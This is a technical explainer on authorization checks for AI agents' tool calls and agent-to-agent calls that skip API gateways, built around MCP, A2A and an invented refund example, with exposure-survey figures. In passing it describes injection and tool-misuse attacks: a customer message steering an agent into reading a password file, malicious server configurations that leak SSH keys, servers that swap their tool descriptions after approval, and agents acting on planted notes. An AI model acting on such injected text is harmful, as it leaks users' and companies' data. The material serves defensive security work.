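# Authorizing AI agents' tool calls and agent-to-agent calls that skip the API gateway

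## Agents, tool calls, gateways and authorization checks

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions step by step and has other programs carry them out. A customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order, check the returns policy and issue a refund. The model itself only produces text. When the next step is an action, that text takes the form of a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Other software receives the request and runs the function. Before the function runs, there should be an authorization check, which decides whether this caller may make this call.

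Companies already check authorization for ordinary software, often at an API gateway. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands that one program offers to others, and an API gateway is a proxy that sits at the edge of a system and authenticates, limits and logs incoming requests. This arrangement suits agents poorly because they do most of their work behind the gateway: over the internal network, between two processes on one machine, or inside a single process. Calls on these routes skip the gateway, so they run without an authorization check unless something else on the route makes one.

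### From model output to executed function

A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model then outputs either an answer for the user or a tool call, which the agent's program parses and sends on. (The process and host in which that program runs are the agent's runtime.) The simplest destination is a function in the same process, in which case no message leaves the program. The other common destination is a separate server that speaks the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use to discover and call tools. The two routes coexist, as the conference organizer AI Engineer points out, and the application around the model can pick either.

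Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, its main software libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the protocol's host, client and server roles. The host is the application that contains the agent. It creates MCP clients, each of which connects to exactly one MCP server. The server offers the tools and can be a remote service or a local process. A stdio server is a local server that exchanges messages with the agent through standard input and output instead of the network.

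A call then goes like this. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back the available tools. The host puts their descriptions in front of the model. When the model's output names one of them, the client sends a `tools/call` request, the server runs the function, and the client hands the result back to the model, which picks the next step. Leaving out some metadata, a request to look up an order is short:

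```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "48213"}}}
```

This message does not establish on whose authority the agent is making the call. A remote server can determine that from a credential in the HTTP headers. Since July 2026, the headers also include the method and the tool's name, so a proxy between the agent and the server can allow or refuse a call without parsing its body. A stdio server receives no HTTP headers, and there is normally no proxy between it and the agent.

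The MCP specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and obtaining the user's consent. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers must implement access controls and validate their inputs, and a person should always be able to refuse a call. But a server whose developer skipped the access controls will still answer `tools/call`. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance published in May, describes authorization in MCP as optional and reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely. The July revision of the specification tightened several authorization rules, but it has little effect on servers whose developers never adopted them.

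### Calls from one agent to another

Agents can also find other agents and give them tasks through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google published in April 2025. Version 1.0 froze in March 2026, and in August 2026 the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the four objects that the protocol standardizes. An Agent Card is a public file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate to it. A message carries text or data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, and an artifact is the task's output.

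The calling agent fetches the card, picks an endpoint and sends a message. The remote agent answers directly or opens a task, which may run for a long time and may pause for more input or for authorization.

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate the division of labor between MCP and A2A with a restaurant manager's agent that needs ingredients urgently. The agent reads the restaurant's inventory through MCP and asks suppliers' agents for quotes through A2A. A supplier's agent may offer a substitute when the item is out of stock, which an ordinary function wouldn't do.

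A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The caller gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the remote agent's tools, memory or plan. A check on the incoming A2A message can therefore determine whether the caller may ask for a refund, but not which functions the remote agent may run to produce one, because the remote agent's model hasn't chosen them yet.

### What an API gateway does and where it sits

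In *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) describe how a gateway handles requests. It maps each request to the right API endpoint, applies that endpoint's policy, such as authentication or a rate limit, and then routes the request to a running instance of the service. A US government security requirement titled *The API must use a gateway* adds authorization, encryption and an audit log of all requests. Having all this in one place helps security staff because they have one configuration to review and one log to search.

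The limits come from the gateway's position. It handles traffic that enters or leaves a system, which engineers call north-south traffic. For traffic between components inside the system, called east-west, companies often use a service mesh, which the security vendor Wiz's *What is an API gateway?* describes as a layer of small proxies beside the individual services. But Chandramouli and Butcher observe that internal callers often reach a company's own APIs directly, without passing through any dedicated layer.

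Zero trust rejects the assumption that a caller can be trusted because of its network location. It makes no meaningful distinction between internal and external callers, so the boundary to defend is the individual service instance.

Weak checks on internal calls were easier to excuse in conventional applications. A programmer wrote those calls in advance, so a request that passed the gateway set off a sequence that someone had at least reviewed. An agent's model chooses the sequence at run time, based on text that may include a stranger's email, so the gateway rules on the first request before the later calls exist. The NSA lists agents' ability to call new tools at run time among the risks that established defenses don't adequately address.

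An MCP gateway is a different component from an API gateway. It is a proxy between agents and MCP servers that can read each tool call and decide whether to allow it. It can check calls that travel over the network, provided the agents have no other way to reach the servers. It can't check function calls inside the agent's process, because they never reach it.

### Authentication, authorization and the parts of a check

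Many bad designs confuse authentication with authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives definitions that are still useful. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request. To authorize is to grant a principal, the entity that holds permissions, access to something. Engineers now also use "authorization" for the check made at the time of the request, which is the sense that matters most here. Proxies commonly confirm a valid login and then forward everything, which authenticates the caller without deciding what the caller may do. The NSA found that MCP implementations with authentication often lack any enforcement by role, so a caller entitled to read records may also be able to delete them.

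An authorization check has two parts, which can run in different places. In the definitions that NIST uses, a policy decision point evaluates the applicable policies and decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point then blocks the request or lets it through. For a refund, the decision point might hold the rule that a support agent may pay out up to a certain sum, and the enforcement point might be a proxy in front of the refund service. Separating the two parts lets one policy serve many enforcement points. However, the policy has no effect on a call if no enforcement point on its route queries the decision point.

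Both parts need information about the caller, which often comes from an access token, a short-lived credential stating who may do what at which service. An authorization server issues the token, the caller attaches it to each request, and the receiving service validates it. In a sample A2A call from the Agentic AI Foundation, it travels in an HTTP header as a bearer token, which means that anyone holding a copy can use it. The token's expiry and its audience, the one service that should accept it, limit the damage from a leaked copy, though the NSA notes that the core MCP specification did not mandate rules for expiry or revocation. Even a correct token can carry too much authority. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, describes an agent that can export 50,000 customer records because the service account behind it can, whatever the user's own rights. A program that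 someone induces to use its own authority for a caller who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Preventing this requires a way to pass the user's identity from one caller to the next.

The other source is a workload identity, a cryptographic identity that a platform issues to a running program rather than to a person or a network address. The program proves its identity by signing with a private key. Jones and Blount mention that Agent Cards can declare SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities, as an authentication method. A network address is a poor substitute because several programs on one machine may share it, and it may pass to a different program after a restart. But a workload identity only establishes which program is calling. An agent manipulated by a malicious message still presents the same valid identity, and functions in the same process share one identity.

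### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer scientists worked out what a good check requires in the 1970s, for machines that many people shared. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances on one computer and had to assume that some of them were malicious. The operating systems of the time restricted which parts of memory a user's program could reach, but they generally suspended that restriction for their own code, so attackers got the operating system to fetch things for them. The operating system had over 100,000 instructions, far too many to validate. Anderson also noted that in most systems a service function could not determine who was calling it. The same problem arises when an agent works through a shared service account.

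Anderson's proposal, which built on work by Butler Lampson and by Scott Graham and Peter Denning, was the reference monitor. It compares every reference that a running program makes, whether to data, to other programs or to devices, with what the user behind the program may reach. It also checks the kind of access, such as reading or writing. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

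- **Always invoked.** It applies to all programs, including the operating system itself.
- **Tamper-proof.** If anyone can alter it, by program or by hand, nobody can vouch for its answers.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyze and test it, exhaustively if necessary, to show that it is correct.

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder named the first requirement complete mediation, a term still in use: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They said the rule applies during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of relying on remembered decisions, because a caller's authority may have changed since the last check.

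Two of their other principles apply to agents. Fail-safe defaults means allowing no access without explicit permission. A mistake in a list of permitted calls tends to block a legitimate call, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden calls lets through a call that should be blocked, and perhaps nobody ever notices. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because unwanted access paths don't show up in normal use and people can find them only by close inspection. A missing authorization check on a tool call doesn't show up in normal use either, since a refund issued without the check still reaches the customer.

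The easiest control to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions telling the model never to refund more than a certain sum. It isn't tamper-proof, because other text that reaches the model can override it. It isn't verifiable either, because nobody can exhaustively test a large language model. An API gateway is much harder to tamper with because it usually runs separately from the agent, but most of the agent's calls don't go through it. A developer can route every tool call through a check inside the agent's process, but that check is easier to tamper with than a gateway because it shares memory with the code it is supposed to restrain.

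Anderson wrote the "always invoked" requirement with a single machine in mind. An agent's calls take several routes, so probably no single component can meet the requirement, and the enforcement points have to meet it jointly. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so any part of a design that violates one needs careful review.

### A refund request in ten calls

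The retailer, tools and numbers in this example are invented. A customer of an online shop writes that a $120 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's support agent handles the request in ten calls.

| No. | Call | Purpose | Route | Through the API gateway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's message | Opens the request | Shop's app to support agent | Yes |
| 2 | `get_order` | Looks up the order | Remote MCP server, internal network | No |
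| 3 | `get_customer` | Fetches contact details and past refunds | Remote MCP server, internal network | No |
| 4 | `read_policy` | Reads the returns policy | Stdio server, same machine | No |
| 5 | `read_attachment` | Opens the customer's photo | Stdio server, same machine | No |
| 6 | `check_return_window` | Compares dates | Function in the agent's process | No |
| 7 | `calculate_refund` | Works out the sum | Function in the agent's process | No |
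| 8 | Refund task | Asks the refund agent to pay | A2A, internal network | No |
| 9 | `update_order` | Marks the order as refunded | Remote MCP server, internal network | No |
| 10 | `send_email` | Confirms the refund to the customer | Function in the agent's process | No |

The count leaves out the support agent's requests to the language model and any calls the refund agent makes to pay. Even without those calls, only one call in ten passes through the gateway, and it is the least consequential. At that point the gateway can verify that the customer has logged in and may use the support chat, but not whether this customer should get $120.

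A call can be properly authorized without passing through the gateway. For example, on calls 2, 3 and 9, which skip the gateway, the remote MCP server could validate an access token and query a decision point to check whether this agent may use this tool on this order. Routing those calls out to the gateway at the edge and back would add delay, and it would add no protection if the gateway only confirmed that the token was valid.

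If the stdio server runs whatever arrives on its standard input, calls 4 and 5 are unchecked calls, meaning they run without an authorization decision at any enforcement point. If `read_attachment` also accepts any file path, a customer's message could mislead the model into requesting a file of passwords instead of a photo of a coffee machine, and the server would return the contents.

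## Which calls skip the gateway, and why teams overlook them

The support agent's nine internal calls took four routes: functions in its own process, a stdio server, a direct connection to a remote server, and A2A. Agents use at least five other routes. For each route, it matters what is sent, whose credentials go with it, and which component could first refuse the call.

### Calls inside the agent's process

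When a tool is a function in the agent's process, the call passes only a name and some arguments in memory. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) traces this step in the code of several agent frameworks, which are libraries for connecting a model to its tools. In LangChain, the program parses the model's output into a tool name and an input, looks up the name in a table and runs the matching function. LangGraph, a related framework, works in much the same way. Both usually check that the arguments have the right shape, for instance that a refund amount is a number. By default, neither checks the values against an authorization policy, so a refund of $120,000 passes as easily as one of $120. A developer can attach a callback, a function that the framework runs at set moments, but a refusal from the callback doesn't reliably stop the tool.

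The function runs with every credential the process holds. The dispatcher, the part of the framework that looks up the function and runs it, is the first component that could refuse the call. If the function then contacts another service, as `send_email` contacts a mail server, that service could refuse too. But it receives an ordinary request from the agent's account, with nothing to identify the tool call that caused it or the customer it was made for.

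A handoff to a sub-agent can also stay inside the process. The sub-agent is a second model-driven loop with its own instructions and tools. It receives the task as text, perhaps with some of the conversation. Its tool list is different, but it uses the same process credentials, so a "read-only" sub-agent is read-only just because nobody gave it a tool that writes. The dispatcher is again the first component that could refuse. In LlamaIndex, another framework, the dispatcher for multi-agent workflows checks that the tool the model picked exists. If it doesn't, the model gets a "not found" result and the framework raises no security event. Handoffs also increase the number of calls. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls by agents and sub-agents within seconds.

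### Servers on the same machine

An MCP client starts a stdio server as a subprocess and writes one message per line to its standard input. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) puts all the request's metadata in the message body, including the optional client identity. Stdio implementations should take credentials from their environment rather than follow the token procedure for HTTP servers, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). In practice, the server often acts with the key in its environment variables, regardless of which user made the request.

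The client can refuse a call before sending it, and the server can refuse it after receiving it. The operating system doesn't separate the two programs by default. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that both may run with equivalent privileges and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". A sandbox added by an administrator can block the server from accessing a password file even if neither program checked the call.

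The command that starts the server should also be checked. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a malicious configuration entry that launches a package and then sends the user's private SSH key to an outside address. This happens before the model makes any tool call.

Other local servers listen on a port at 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself. HTTP requests to them may carry an access token, but they never leave the machine, so no gateway elsewhere on the network receives them. A stdio server takes input only from the client that started it, whereas any process on the machine may be able to connect to an open port. A web page can sometimes connect too, through DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's domain name first points to a harmless address and then to the local machine. The server uses its own credentials no matter who calls, which makes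 it a potential confused deputy. The agent's client can refuse the agent's calls, but only the server can refuse calls from other sources. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends using stdio, requiring a token, or using a local socket with restricted access.

### Calls across the internal network

A developer who wants a fast connection may write a service's internal address into the agent's code. The agent then sends requests directly to the service, usually over HTTP or gRPC (a protocol for calls between programs), using its service account, a shared key or a user's token. Lyzr's *Gateway Bypass in AI Infrastructure* (2026), an article from a company that sells an agent platform, lists such addresses as a common cause of traffic that bypasses the gateway. In a service mesh, the proxies beside the agent and the service could refuse the connection before the service receives anything.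 Without a mesh, a network policy (a set of rules about which programs may connect to which) could block it. If the connection isn't blocked, the service itself has to decide whether to allow the request.

An A2A call takes the same path but carries a task, normally with the calling agent's token. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) finds that A2A handles discovery and uses signatures to protect integrity but leaves all authorization and identity decisions to other protocols. The mesh or network policy could refuse the connection, but refusing a particular task requires reading the message, which only a proxy that understands A2A or the receiving agent can do. If the receiving agent accepts the task, it runs its own tools with its own credentials.

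Agents that use a message queue never connect to each other. One leaves a job and the other collects it later. The broker, the program that runs the queue, can refuse to let an agent write or read. But the agent that collects the job acts with its own credentials, and the requester's token may have expired or never have been stored with the job. Model Context Protocol describes an attack that uses a shared queue between MCP servers that keep sessions. An attacker guesses a user's session identifier and sends an event with it to one server, which puts the event in the queue. A second server fetches the event by that identifier and delivers it to the user's client, which acts on it. If the servers store events under the user's identity as well as the session identifier, guessing the session identifier is not enough.

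Shared memory, such as a database of notes that several agents read, is a looser version of the same route. One agent writes a note, and another agent's model may take it as an instruction. The NSA describes this problem with MCP agents, where later agents misread an earlier agent's output as commands. Access controls on the store can limit who writes, but the reading agent's runtime is the first component that could refuse the resulting action. NHI Management Group's *What should teams do when agent traffic bypasses the AI gateway?* gives a good test for queues and handoffs, which is whether anything evaluated the next action against current policy.

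### Programs the agent runs, and tools in a provider's cloud

Coding agents and many others have a tool that runs scripts or shell commands. The tool call contains a line of text, but the program it starts can read files, open connections, launch other programs and use any credentials it finds on the machine. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* describes a developer who puts a personal GitHub token and a Slack token into an agent's configuration file, so nobody can tell the agent's actions from the developer's. Okta sells identity software, but the practice is easy to recognize. The runtime could refuse the command before it starts, but the text of a command is a poor guide to its effects, since a script called `cleanup.sh` might delete a database. A sandbox is the first component that can restrict what the program does once it is running.

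Finally, some model providers call tools from their own servers. The tools may be the provider's own, such as web search, or may sit on an MCP server that the developer names in the request to the model. The provider's cloud makes the call while the model is still working on its answer, and for an MCP server it presents an access token that the developer supplied. Unless the provider offers an approval step, the agent's program can prevent a call only by leaving the tool out of the request. If the MCP server belongs to the company, the call arrives from outside and may well pass through the API gateway. If it belongs to someone else, the call doesn't pass through any of the company's systems.

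### Enforcement points on each route

In the table below, "call" means a component can refuse an individual call if someone builds the check. "Connection" means it can refuse access to a destination but can't tell calls apart. "Effects" means it can only block the files or connections that the tool tries to use while running.

| Route | Agent's runtime | Sandbox | Network policy or mesh | MCP gateway | Receiving side |
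|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function in the process | Call | Effects | Effects | No | Call, in the function's own code |
| Handoff in the process | Call | Effects | Effects | No | Call, in the same process |
| Stdio server | Call | Effects | Effects | Only if the gateway starts the server | Call |
| Server on the local host | Call, for this agent only | Connection | Effects | Only if the gateway runs on that machine | Call |
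| Direct call between services | Call | Connection | Connection; a mesh may also read headers | Call, if it is an MCP call routed that way | Call |
| A2A call | Call | Connection | Connection; a mesh may also read headers | Call, if the gateway supports A2A | Call |
| Queue or shared memory | Call, at both ends | Connection | Connection | No | Broker or store: reads and writes |
| Code or command-line program | Call, before it starts | Effects | Effects | No | Call, at any service it contacts |
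| Tool in a provider's cloud | Choice of tools only | No | No | Call, if the MCP server is behind it | Call |

Of the agent's own components, only the runtime has some control over every route, but it is also the easiest to tamper with. The receiving side often can't determine which user or tool call a request came from, although in theory it is just as good a place to authorize calls.

### Why teams overlook these calls

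A gateway's dashboard counts only the requests that reach the gateway, so its numbers look healthy no matter how much traffic goes elsewhere. For the refund, the shop's dashboard would show one request from a logged-in customer and no errors. Lyzr argues that this is worse than having no gateway, because a company without one at least knows that it can't see its agents' calls. That seems too strong, since the gateway still protects the calls it handles, but the dashboard does create false confidence. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit, reported that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their environments. Yet most enterprises in the same survey, which the security vendor Token Security commissioned, claimed strong visibility into their agents, according to the Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026).

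Policies also go out of date. An administrator writes gateway rules for known endpoints, while an agent learns what an MCP server offers when it connects. A developer can add a tool to a server and the agent can call it the same day. The NSA notes that a server can often change its capabilities after users have approved it, without needing new approval. In one demonstration it cites, a malicious server advertised a harmless instruction at installation, then switched to a malicious one after its second use to extract WhatsApp messages. A list of permitted endpoints can still keep out new tools if everything not on it is blocked, although Lyzr concludes that nobody can write such a list when some endpoints will appear only after deployment. The list works only on routes with an enforcement point, and only if its entries are individual tools rather than whole servers.

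In code, a tool looks like any other function. To create one, a developer typically adds a line above an existing function and a description for the model to read. This involves no new endpoint, firewall change or API registration, which are the events that usually trigger a security review. Yet a model now decides when the function runs, instead of a programmer. Argument validation can also mislead teams, because a framework that rejects a malformed order number appears to be checking the call, but it will accept a well-formed order number that belongs to another customer.

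Teams also overlook these calls because they divide the work of checking them. The network team confirms that the connection is encrypted and permitted, and the identity team confirms that the agent's account is valid. The application team assumes that a request that got this far must be allowed, so nobody has decided whether this agent may refund this order. The protocol documents divide the work in a similar way. A2A leaves authorization to other protocols, and Model Context Protocol makes companies that run stdio servers at reduced privilege responsible for enforcing the isolation.

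*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey, asked who is primarily responsible for how agents authenticate and gain access. Security teams came first with 28%, followed by development or engineering with 21% and IT with 19%. Identity teams got 9%, and another 9% of organizations had no clear owner. With ownership this scattered, some teams are probably waiting for another to act, though the survey doesn't prove it.

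Some teams avoid the gateway deliberately, and they may be right to. Models often send answers piece by piece over an open connection, and a gateway tuned for short requests can slow delivery noticeably. Running a remote MCP server also used to require a load balancer that kept sending each client to the same copy of the server, a shared session store, and a gateway that inspected message contents (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July 2026 revision of MCP removed those requirements, so a team that ruled out a gateway before then should probably reconsider.

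Security advice can also lead teams to bypass the gateway. HashiCorp's *MCP server best practices* recommends running the MCP server for Vault, HashiCorp's password and key store, locally to limit its exposure. The NSA likewise recommends deploying MCP servers locally when possible. This is sensible protection against outsiders, but a remote gateway can't check an agent's calls to a local server, so a team that follows the advice needs a check in the runtime or the server instead.

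### Surveys of monitoring and shared credentials

Several surveys published in 2026 give a rough idea of how common weak oversight is. Those from Gravitee (2026), Salt Security, and Okta (*Global CISO Insights 2026*, 2026) are by companies that sell related products. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, funded Baron's survey and helped write its questionnaire, according to SecurityBrief US. The news outlet VentureBeat ran its own survey.

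| Survey | Sample | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives, US and UK | Agents not actively monitored and secured | 47% of agents |
| Salt Security | 327 security professionals | No visibility into machine-to-machine traffic | 48.9% of organizations |
| Okta | Over 300 security executives | Can confidently say where agents are, what they can access and what they may do | Fewer than half |
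| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals | Identity an agent typically uses when it acts (several answers allowed) | 43% shared service account, 36% dedicated identity, 31% a person's identity |
| VentureBeat | 107 self-selected respondents | Every agent has its own scoped, managed identity | 32% of organizations |

Gravitee's figure needs the most care. Its press release puts the unmonitored share at 47%, while CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) gives 53% for the same survey. The two add up to 100%, so somebody may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares. Gravitee extrapolated the headline number of agents, roughly 3.1 million, by applying the average of 36.9 agents per company to about 85,000 large British and American businesses. A few respondents with very many agents could raise that average a lot.

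Salt's figure, which comes from a summary by Claw Times, covers traffic between all kinds of programs, and much of that traffic may not involve an agent.

The surveys agree more closely on shared credentials than their headlines suggest. Baron's 43% is close to the 45.6% of teams that use shared API keys for agents in Gravitee's survey, as reported by Claw Times. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) takes its much higher number from the VentureBeat survey, but that number includes companies where only some agents share credentials. The summary of Baron's survey also says that 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, but the detailed results show only that 68% cannot do so "very clearly".

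None of these figures measures the share of calls that run without an authorization decision. A company can monitor an agent closely and still let every call through. A server can check each call from a shared account even if it can't identify which agent made each one. The surveys suggest that many companies probably have unchecked calls, but a company has to measure its own calls to learn the share.

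### Whether a good network policy closes the gap

Many engineers would respond by pointing to their internal network policy. In *The AI Agent Accountability Gap*, written for the network-security vendor Tigera, Baroi says the reaction the company hears most often is "We're already covered."

On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers, an administrator can block all outgoing connections from agents and then permit a few destinations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) combines such a policy with an agent gateway, which is an MCP gateway that also handles A2A. The gateway sits in front of every tool server and every other agent. If the policy permits no other path to them, an agent cannot connect to a tool server directly. For each call it receives, the gateway sends details of the agent, user, tool, arguments and session to a policy engine for a decision.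 On network routes, this comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that the check is always invoked.

In that design, though, the policy engine decides whether to allow the tool call, and the network policy only stops the agent from bypassing the engine. Without the gateway, a network policy that lets the shop's support agent reach the order server permits both `get_order` and `update_order`, because they use the same connection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether an endpoint is reachable from whether the call is within the caller's authority, task and data limits. Some service meshes can control access more finely, because their proxies can read HTTP headers and MCP's headers now include the tool's name. Such a mesh could allow `get_order` and refuse `update_order`, but it would still need to read the message body to find out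 whose order it is.

A receiving server can always refuse a call itself, so Lyzr overstates the role of mesh policy by calling it the only enforcement point for internal traffic. Some products log each connection and the network policy rule that allowed it, contrary to Baroi's claim that network policies leave no audit trail. Such a log can show that the support agent connected to the order server, but not that it changed an order.

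The bigger gap is on the agent's own machine, where five of the shop's ten calls go to a stdio server or a function in the process. A network policy can't refuse any of them. Some matter less than others. `check_return_window` compares dates and touches nothing that needs protection. `calculate_refund` affects money only through the payment that follows, where the refund agent can check the amount. `read_policy` is harmless as long as it opens only the returns policy.

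`read_attachment` is more worrying, because a network policy won't stop it from opening the password file. `send_email` does need a connection to the mail server, but the administrator has to allow that connection for the agent to do its job, and the tool can use it to send one customer's details to another. The shop could move both tools to remote servers behind the gateway and accept an extra network trip for each call. If it keeps them on the agent's machine, it needs to sandbox `read_attachment` and check `send_email` calls in the runtime.

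## Finding the calls and measuring how many are checked

No single search finds every call, because each route leaves evidence in a different place. A direct connection appears in network records, a stdio server appears only on the machine where it runs, and a function in the agent's process may leave no trace outside the program. It therefore makes sense to start with the easiest methods and use their results to decide where the more laborious ones are worth running.

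### Listing agents and their owners

Much of the first list comes from records the company already has. Cloud platforms that host agents can list them, the identity system can list service accounts, and a search of the company's code for agent frameworks turns up programs nobody registered. Each entry needs to name an owner who can explain what the agent is for, and to list the accounts it uses, the machines it runs on and the tools it should be calling. The NSA also wants the list to include versions, patch history and known security concerns.

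Another way to find these calls is to compare model providers' bills with the company's own usage records. If a bill is higher than the records can explain, some program is probably calling a model directly. Lyzr recommends this comparison, along with checking who holds keys for the providers, and says both take minutes. Calls to a model on the company's own hardware won't appear on these bills.

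Compiling the list takes mostly staff time, and the list goes out of date as developers connect agents to new tools. US and allied security agencies published guidance in May 2026 telling organizations to establish what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to check again as the agent changes. Kovalsky argues in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that few US agencies can do this on demand. Netskope, the security vendor where Kovalsky works, sponsored a survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders, and only 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI's use of APIs.

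The list should record everything an agent's credentials can reach, even if the agent never uses most of it. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, a sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations.

### Reading configuration files

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, reads its MCP servers from files such as `.mcp.json` in the project folder and `~/.claude.json` in the user's home directory. An entry with a launch command is a stdio server, and an entry with a web address and a connection type is a remote one. The files therefore show which servers the agent can use and how its calls will reach them. Teams often commit `.mcp.json` to the project's code repository, where a search can find it without access to anyone's laptop.

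Several tools read the configuration files automatically. FastMCP scans those of Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Goose, along with project-level files. Aguara reports the client, the file's path, and each server's name, launch command, arguments and environment variables. The environment variables often contain keys, so Aguara's report needs as much protection as the files.

Collecting the results from every laptop is harder. agent-bom's *Endpoint Fleet* describes a scan that runs on each laptop and sends its findings to a central inventory, but the scan is opt-in, so it misses people who never run it. Server-side agents are left to a separate inventory. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that its Defender security software can discover more than 25 types of local agents and MCP servers on managed Windows and macOS devices. The feature is still in preview and, according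 to Microsoft's documentation, requires a Plan 2 license, a supported version of Windows and the commercial cloud. For each agent, Defender records the user, device, process, automatic-approval status and any MCP servers it detects. Microsoft counts one user running Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device as a single agent, so there can be far fewer entries than configurations.

Configuration files also leave out some servers. An application built with Anthropic's Agent SDK can register an MCP server inside its own process, and Claude Code skips any entry of that type in a file. The files also omit internal addresses in the agent's code and ordinary functions that a developer has turned into tools, so finding those takes a search of the source code. An entry in a file proves only that somebody configured the server, since the user may have disabled it or never approved it.

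### Scanning the internal network

The NSA recommends that organizations regularly scan their networks for MCP servers. It names four kinds to look for:

- servers that anyone can use without logging in
- servers with known security flaws or outdated versions
- servers that somebody installed or runs outside the company's change control
- servers with open connections to or from the internet

Someone has to compare the scan results with the list of agents and tools, because a scan alone can't identify an unauthorized server. MCP servers may change ports, so the NSA suggests repeating the scan and reporting what has changed since the previous one.

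A scanner sends MCP's opening message to each address and port and checks whether the reply follows the protocol. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used this method on 28,715 candidates from Shodan and FOFA, two search engines for internet-connected devices, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 of those and found one false positive, so a positive result is fairly trustworthy. The review doesn't show how many servers the method missed.

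An internal scanner could miss many servers if it tries only IP addresses. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a public scan in which 38.5% of MCP services answered only to a hostname. The scanner therefore needs the names from the company's own DNS and routing configuration. It also needs to run often. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 464 public servers in one scan and found that 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Servers inside a company may last longer, but a quarterly scan would probably still miss a server that a developer runs for only a week.

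The scanner can't reach stdio servers or servers that listen only on 127.0.0.1. Firewalls between parts of the network can hide others, so large companies need a scanner in each part. The scanner also has to request Agent Cards to find A2A agents. Scanning takes little effort, and most of the work is tracing each unknown server to an owner. The security team needs to know about the scan in advance because it looks like the start of an attack.

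A server that lists its tools to anyone doesn't necessarily let anyone call them. According to Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, about 70% of the exposed servers returned their full list to an anonymous caller, but only about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool. Censys listed tools but never ran one. Wiz avoided tools that write or delete, so it couldn't confirm that those would have worked. Inside a company, the server's owner can safely check by calling a tool without credentials on a test copy.

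### Exposure counts on the public internet

Outside researchers can't scan companies' internal networks, so the published counts cover servers reachable from the internet. The earliest cited here is Goldberg's 2025 count in *Exposing the Unseen*.

| Source | Method | Servers found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Shodan search | 1,862 | All 119 checked by hand listed their tools without a login |
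| Censys | Its own probe, April 2026 | 12,520 services on 8,758 IP addresses | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
| Zhou and colleagues | Shodan and FOFA, then a protocol handshake | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla | Eleven sources, then active tests, July 2026 | 640, of which 414 tested | 91.8% of those tested had no OAuth |
| Wiz | Survey of cloud environments | At least one exposed server in about 1 in 6 environments with MCP | About 42% of exposed servers returned real data |

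Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens, while the 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues is the share with no authentication at all. Zhou and colleagues found that another 29% of servers required a fixed key instead of OAuth, so about 70% of their servers lacked OAuth. Some of the difference between 70% and 91.8% may come from which servers Padilla was able to test.

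Censys started collecting data on April 24 and had found more than 21,000 servers by May 6, but much of that growth probably came from its scanner finding servers that already existed. The scans also differ on protocol versions. Wiz reports that nearly all the servers it found used the original version from November 2024, while Censys found 89.4% on the version from March 2025. A client and server negotiate the version when they connect, so the result may depend on which version the scanner offers. A company looking for outdated servers should try several versions.

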